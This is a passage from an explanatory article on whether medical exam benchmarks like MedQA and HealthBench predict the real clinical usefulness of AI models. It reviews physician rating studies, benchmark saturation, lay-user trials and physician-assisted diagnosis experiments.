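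The systems first answered 500 MedQA questions, then responded to 500 HealthBench prompts. The third stage used 100 questions that doctors at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, had asked the hospital's own GPT model in their daily work. Twelve US physicians rated the answers to these questions from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians rated each answer, for a total of 1,800 ratings. Dennstädt reports the results in *Medicine*, an article for the German news site heise.

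| System | MedQA (%) | HealthBench | Physicians' rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

Across the five systems with all three scores, the rank correlation between MedQA and HealthBench is 0.9. Among the three general models it is 0.5, because Gemini and GPT swap ranks between the two tests. In the 2025 version, which tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the three general models ranked in the same order on both tests, so the correlation was 1.

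The five systems ranked in the same order on MedQA as in the physicians' ratings, which would happen by chance one time in 120. This is good evidence that an exam can still sort a mixed group of systems. The evidence is weaker for the three general models alone, because their order would match by chance one time in six and their ratings are within 0.1 of one another.

The sizes of the gaps between MedQA scores are more misleading than the order of the models. Of 500 MedQA questions, Claude answered only three more correctly than OpenEvidence, but it scored 14 points higher on HealthBench and the physicians rated it 0.28 higher. Gemini beat Claude by 36 MedQA questions, yet the physicians rated the two almost equally. A department that saw only the MedQA scores would have grouped Claude with the clinical products.

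HealthBench scores can't be read as absolute levels either. OpenEvidence and UpToDate have the same MedQA scores in both versions of the study, but their HealthBench scores fell from about 75 in the first version to about 62 in the second. The drop may be due to the change in grader, from a single language model to a panel of three.

The study suggests that a department shouldn't assume a clinical product gives better answers than a leading general model. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that the general models beat the clinical tools both on average and on most of the individual doctors' questions. The clinical products did about as well as the AI summaries in Google Search. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the doctors' questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models. The physicians' safety ratings showed no statistically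 significant difference between the systems.

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that both companies dispute the findings. Peer reviewers had warned that the general models' training data might have included the public MedQA and HealthBench questions, so the researchers added the doctors' questions. This makes the third stage the most convincing, although Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, thinks it may favor general models because they write more fluently. OpenEvidence alleges an undisclosed conflict of interest, which the researchers deny. A later study found OpenEvidence superior, but the company helped design the study's data collection and paid the physicians who rated the answers.

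These results don't show that medical training is useless, because neither company discloses which model its product is built on. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and found that several medical models did better than the general models they came from. The medical version of Gemma 3 27B, for instance, scored 0.50 overall on the fixed-answer tasks, compared with 0.46 for the general version. GPT-5.2 scored 0.62, so medical training can improve a model and still leave it well behind a stronger general one.

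### Reading a model's exam score like a doctor's

When a doctor passes an exam, examiners infer much that the exam didn't test, because people learn medicine in broadly similar ways. Someone who answers the hard questions can usually handle the easy ones and has probably spent time with patients. The same score supports these inferences about a model only if the model's knowledge has a similar pattern.

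García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) examined this using Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They gave 839 questions to GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and to Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5. They ran each of these six setups once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt to act as an expert, for a total of 12 configurations.

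The best model configuration answered 94.8% of questions correctly, and the other top configurations scored close to that. On the 828 questions with complete data for both people and models, all 12 configurations answered the same 668 correctly, so at most 160 questions could distinguish any of the configurations, and fewer still could distinguish the best ones.

The researchers compared the share of human candidates who answered each question correctly with the share of configurations that did. The rank correlation was 0.40 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.45), so questions that were hard for people were only moderately likely to be hard for models.

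A ceiling effect alone would lower this correlation, since most questions were equally easy for every configuration. To account for the models' general advantage, the researchers simulated models that found the same questions hard as people did but were uniformly better at all of them. This predicted a correlation of 0.63, well above the observed one. The models therefore seem to differ from people in which questions they find hard, as well as in how well they do overall.

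Questions with images were one weak point. Even when the model received the image, its odds of answering correctly were about a third of its odds on other questions. A model that gets 95% of the other questions right would therefore get about 86% of those with images right. A radiology or dermatology department could easily miss such a weakness in an overall score of 94%.

When the models chose a wrong option, they picked the one most popular with human candidates about as often as its plausibility would predict. Their wrong answers were therefore not obviously strange, even though they had trouble with different questions than the candidates did. The study covers one year's exams and two developers' models, and it did not measure clinical work. It gives a reason not to assume that a model with a doctor's score has a doctor's abilities, but it can't show how much better or worse the model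 would do with patients.

### Whether harder tests and composite indices help

Harder general tests separate models again, but often not for long. Artificial Analysis combines several tests into its Intelligence Index. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 of the index removed MMLU-Pro, and in September 2026 the index dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Stanford HAI (2026) observes that tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate within months.

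User votes don't separate the leaders much better. In March 2026, the best models from the first- and fourth-ranked companies on the Arena leaderboard (formerly LM Arena) were 22 rating points apart. With that gap, users would prefer the first company's model about 53% of the time.

A test can also be too hard to separate models well. MedXpertQA is the hardest fixed-answer benchmark in Medmarks, with about ten options per question. Large models averaged about 29% on it and the smallest about 15%, a gap of 14 points. On an easier test of medical codes, the gap was 53 points.

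Scores on small tests can also be unstable. When Warner and colleagues changed the order of the answer options on a set of 100 difficult questions, Grok 4's score moved by as much as 11 points, compared with 2 points when they repeated the test in the same order. An 11-point change is larger than the gap between many leading models.

Even if a harder test reliably separates the strongest models, it may not rank them in the same order as clinical tasks do. Medmarks allows a partial check because it scores 12 models on both fixed-answer tasks, such as exam questions and medical calculations, and open-ended ones, such as patients' questions and diagnostic reasoning. Language models grade the open-ended answers. The rank correlation between the two overall scores is 0.55 across the 12 models, but −0.14 among the eight with the highest fixed-answer scores.

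Gemini 3 Pro accounts for much of the disagreement between fixed-answer and open-ended scores, because it ranks first on the former and eighth on the latter. One of the graders, GPT-5 mini, might favor OpenAI's models, but the scores still disagree when those models are excluded. With eight models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.77 to 0.62, so a fairly strong link is still possible.

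Replacing the fixed-answer tasks with MMLU-Pro gives a similar result. Seven of the models have MMLU-Pro scores from Vals AI, though sometimes with different reasoning settings, and these scores have a correlation of 0.29 with the models' open-ended scores. The correlation falls to −0.14 without GPT-OSS-20B, which is last on both measures. In the *Nature Medicine* study, GPT-5.2 had the best HealthBench score of the three general models but has the lowest MMLU-Pro score. These samples are tiny, but they provide no evidence that MMLU-Pro helps distinguish the strongest models. Its pooled correlation with clinical performance was also no higher than MMLU's.

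A composite index is a steadier measure than a single test. Zhu's average of 11 benchmarks predicted performance on work tasks well, but the models differed widely in ability. None of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's current index is specifically medical, so the index may be little help in predicting performance on clinical tasks that depend on things general tests don't measure.

Tests built from medical work can still show clear differences between leading models. Vals AI's *MedCode* (2026) tests how well models assign billing codes to medical records, which requires close reading of the records but is not a clinical task. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 63.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.1%. That gap of 4.5 points compares with 0.6 on MMLU-Pro. In earlier Vals AI results, most leading models scored between 49% and 53% on MedCode, and Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 55.9%,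 though it was cheaper than several of the models it beat.

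## When patients and clinicians use the model

Nearly all the scores so far come from models working alone. In practice, a patient or clinician usually decides what to ask the model and what to do with its answer, so a benchmark that predicts the model's performance could still be a poor guide to the final decision. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a randomized study of 1,298 UK adults, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They registered the design and analysis plan for the human experiment before collecting data.

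### Three models and ten everyday illnesses

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right level of care for each: self-care, a routine appointment, an urgent appointment, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions.

Participants imagined being the patient, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before answering, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups provided 600 responses. The researchers also gave the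 full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
| Model mentions a relevant condition when talking with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant conditions per participant's answer (95% interval) | 0.42 to 0.54 | 0.39 to 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.43 | 0.55 to 0.67 |

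People using a model named at least one relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of a little under half. Model users chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, which favored longer answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap was smaller on the level-of-care question, which allowed only one choice and on which the models alone averaged 56.3%.

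The models also rank differently at each stage. Llama 3 named relevant conditions most often when working alone, Command R+ did so most often in conversation, and GPT-4o's users named the most in their answers. Some of these differences could be due to chance, and three models are far too few to establish a correlation.

### Whether MedQA or simulated patients predicted the results

Bean and colleagues then checked whether a benchmark predicted how well users did. They selected 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the conditions relevant to their scenarios and compared each model's accuracy on them with its users' results in the matching scenario. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

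This is strong evidence of a level gap, but it hardly tests whether MedQA ranks models correctly. The comparison has 30 points, one for each combination of model and scenario, so it mostly measures whether people do better on scenarios whose topics the models know well. A department wants to know whether people do better with models that have higher overall scores, and the comparison has only three data points on that, one per model.

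Some of the question sets were also tiny. Anemia and pneumonia had 40 questions each, but tinnitus had six, so one wrong answer changed its score by 17 points. Noise this large would weaken the correlation even if topic knowledge mattered. The researchers added the benchmark comparison after registering their plan, so it is more exploratory than the main experiment.

They also ran 300 conversations in which a language model replaced the human participants and played the patient. The simulated patients did better than real people, choosing the right level of care 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They were also much more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the ten simulated patients either all chose correctly or all chose wrongly.

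For level of care, the regression slopes between simulated and real results were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. A slope of 0.33 means that real users did about 3 points better on a scenario where simulated ones did 10 points better. Bean and colleagues call this weakly predictive, but the slopes are small partly because the simulated scores were nearly all 0% or 100%, a much wider spread than real scores usually have. A slope can be converted to a correlation with

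r = t / √(t² + n − 2),

where t is the slope divided by its standard error and n is the number of scenarios. If the published margins are 95% intervals, the correlations are about 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. Simulated patients may therefore have given a fair idea of which scenarios people would find hard, although with ten scenarios these figures are very uncertain. For naming conditions, the slopes were zero or slightly negative, so the simulation was no help.

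### Where the conversations broke down

The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the full scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversation, partly because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model.

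Doctors draw out such details by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final one in 66 of 80 new outpatients.

Users were only slightly better than chance at picking relevant conditions from the models' suggestions. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant, and 38.7% of the conditions in users' final answers were relevant. The models' advice was also sometimes inconsistent. Two users described a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

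Users named a relevant condition about half as often as the models mentioned one. If that ratio held, users of a model that always mentioned a relevant condition would name one about 50% of the time, close to the control group's rate. If one model mentioned relevant conditions 10 percentage points more often than another, its users would name them 5 points more often, and a study would need about 1,500 responses per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The ratio may not hold, though, because Command R+ mentioned relevant conditions most often but its users named the fewest.

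The data are from 2024, and newer models may ask better questions or explain their suggestions more clearly. The participants were also reading about an invented illness, without the worry or physical sensations of a real one. A better-designed product might help too. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions of a structured assistant, in a study offered to 5,960 US adults. Users of the structured versions more often felt prepared for their appointment and confident about what to ask. Clinicians rated those conversations as more comprehensive but about equally safe. The study measured ratings, not whether people made correct decisions.

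### Physicians diagnosing rare blood diseases

Specialists know which facts matter and can judge a model's suggestions better than the public can, so the results for lay users may not apply to a hospital department. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models and physicians at a Chinese hospital. They first gave seven models 158 unpublished admission records covering nine rare blood diseases and asked for the ten most likely diagnoses. The best model, o1-preview, listed the correct diagnosis in 70.3% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 came second.

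Twenty-eight physicians, seven at each of four levels of experience, then diagnosed five cases each. They gave one answer unaided, a second after seeing a list of ten diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and a third after reading its reasoning. The list improved their scores significantly, but the reasoning did not significantly improve them further. Physicians who had just finished residency and attending physicians from other specialties improved, but the hematologists, whose unaided scores were much higher, did not improve significantly.

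When the correct diagnosis was missing from the list, the odds that a physician would fail to improve were about 46 times as high (95% interval 6 to 5,868). Yu and colleagues conclude that wrong output misleads physicians. Some answers did get worse, but the figure mostly reflects their definition of improvement, which required reaching the correct diagnosis. A physician who had already missed a rare disease was unlikely to think of it after reading a list that omitted it.

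The models also tended to do well on the same cases as the hospital's doctors. The rank correlation between the accuracy of the original admission diagnosis and how high the models ranked the correct disease was 0.65. This overlap limits how much a model can help, because a correct suggestion adds nothing if the doctor already has the answer. *RareLens* (2026), which describes a rare-disease model, notes that collaboration helps most when people and models make different mistakes.

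### How much of a better model's lead reaches the decision

The accuracy of a physician who sees a model's advice can be approximated by

assisted accuracy = p + (1 − p) × q × a − p × w × d.

Here p is the share of cases the physician gets right alone. The model is right on a share q of the cases the physician gets wrong, and the physician accepts the correction with probability a. The model is wrong on a share w of the cases the physician gets right, and the physician switches to the model's wrong answer with probability d. A benchmark score is informative about q and w, but a and d depend on the physician and on how the advice looks.

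All five numbers can be calculated from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a dermatology study by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026). Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the answer and sources from a system that searches medical literature and runs on Llama 4 Scout. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts give p = 0.71, q = 0.80, a = 0.64, w = 0.09 and d = 0.35. The formula then gives 83.4%, which is slightly too high because physicians abandoned six correct answers that the system had supported.

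On the same questions, the system alone was right 87.5% of the time. Suppose a stronger model had q = 0.90 and w = 0.05, and physicians treated its advice in the same way. Its own accuracy would be 93.5%, 6 points higher, but the physicians' accuracy would rise by only 3 points.

When physicians thought at least one source supported the system's answer, they accepted 77% of its corrections, compared with 34% otherwise. But they also kept their own correct answer against wrong advice in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when no source seemed to support the advice. A model with convincing errors could therefore do more harm than a less accurate one whose errors are easy to spot.

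In a randomized trial in kidney medicine, clinicians accepted the model's suggestions less often. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, had 97 clinicians, most of them nephrologists, list up to three diagnoses for difficult cases. Clinicians without AI included the correct diagnosis 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for those who saw GPT-5's suggestions and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. Clinicians corrected their answer in 85 of the 178 cases where they were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right.

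The clinicians in the AI group were right 25.4% of the time before they saw the suggestions, well below the control group. Perhaps they put less effort into their first answers because they knew help was coming. With the suggestions, their accuracy was 32 points higher than on their first answers, but 20 points higher than the control group's. The blood disease and dermatology studies had no separate control group, so their gains may be overstated for the same reason.

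### The missing comparison between models

None of these three studies shows whether a model with a higher benchmark score helps clinicians more, because the clinicians in each study received advice from only one model. Yu and colleagues ranked seven models working without physicians, and Chanda and colleagues compared five, but neither tested whether the ranking held when physicians used the models. No 2026 trial appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to different models on the same cases.

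A study of brain scans comes closest to testing whether a better model gives more help. *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists' Diagnostic Performance* tested ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that assistance improved radiologists' lists of three possible diagnoses. But the two models' own accuracy did not differ significantly, so comparing them could reveal little about that question.

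Comparing separate trials doesn't solve the problem. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes an earlier trial of 50 physicians, in which the median diagnostic score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The gain in the kidney trial was much larger, which could be because GPT-5 is more helpful or because the trials differed in other ways. The control group in the GPT-4 trial could use conventional reference sources, while Bentegeac and colleagues' control group had no alternative resources. The cases and the format of the advice also differed.

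*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025) reports a pooled gain of 0.20 standard deviations across 15 studies and 498 physicians, with improvements for several models. These averages have the same problem, since each model was tested with different cases, physicians and instructions.

A direct test would show every clinician the same cases in the same interface and rotate the models, so that each model's advice appeared with each case but no clinician saw a case twice. It would need enough models to estimate a correlation and enough decisions per model to measure each model's effect. Dividing the 140 diagnoses in the blood disease study among all seven models would have left 20 for each, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. With 200 decisions per model, the error would fall to about 3.5 points. Ten models would then require 2,000 decisions,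 fewer than the 2,400 responses that Bean and colleagues collected, though physicians are much harder to recruit than members of the public.
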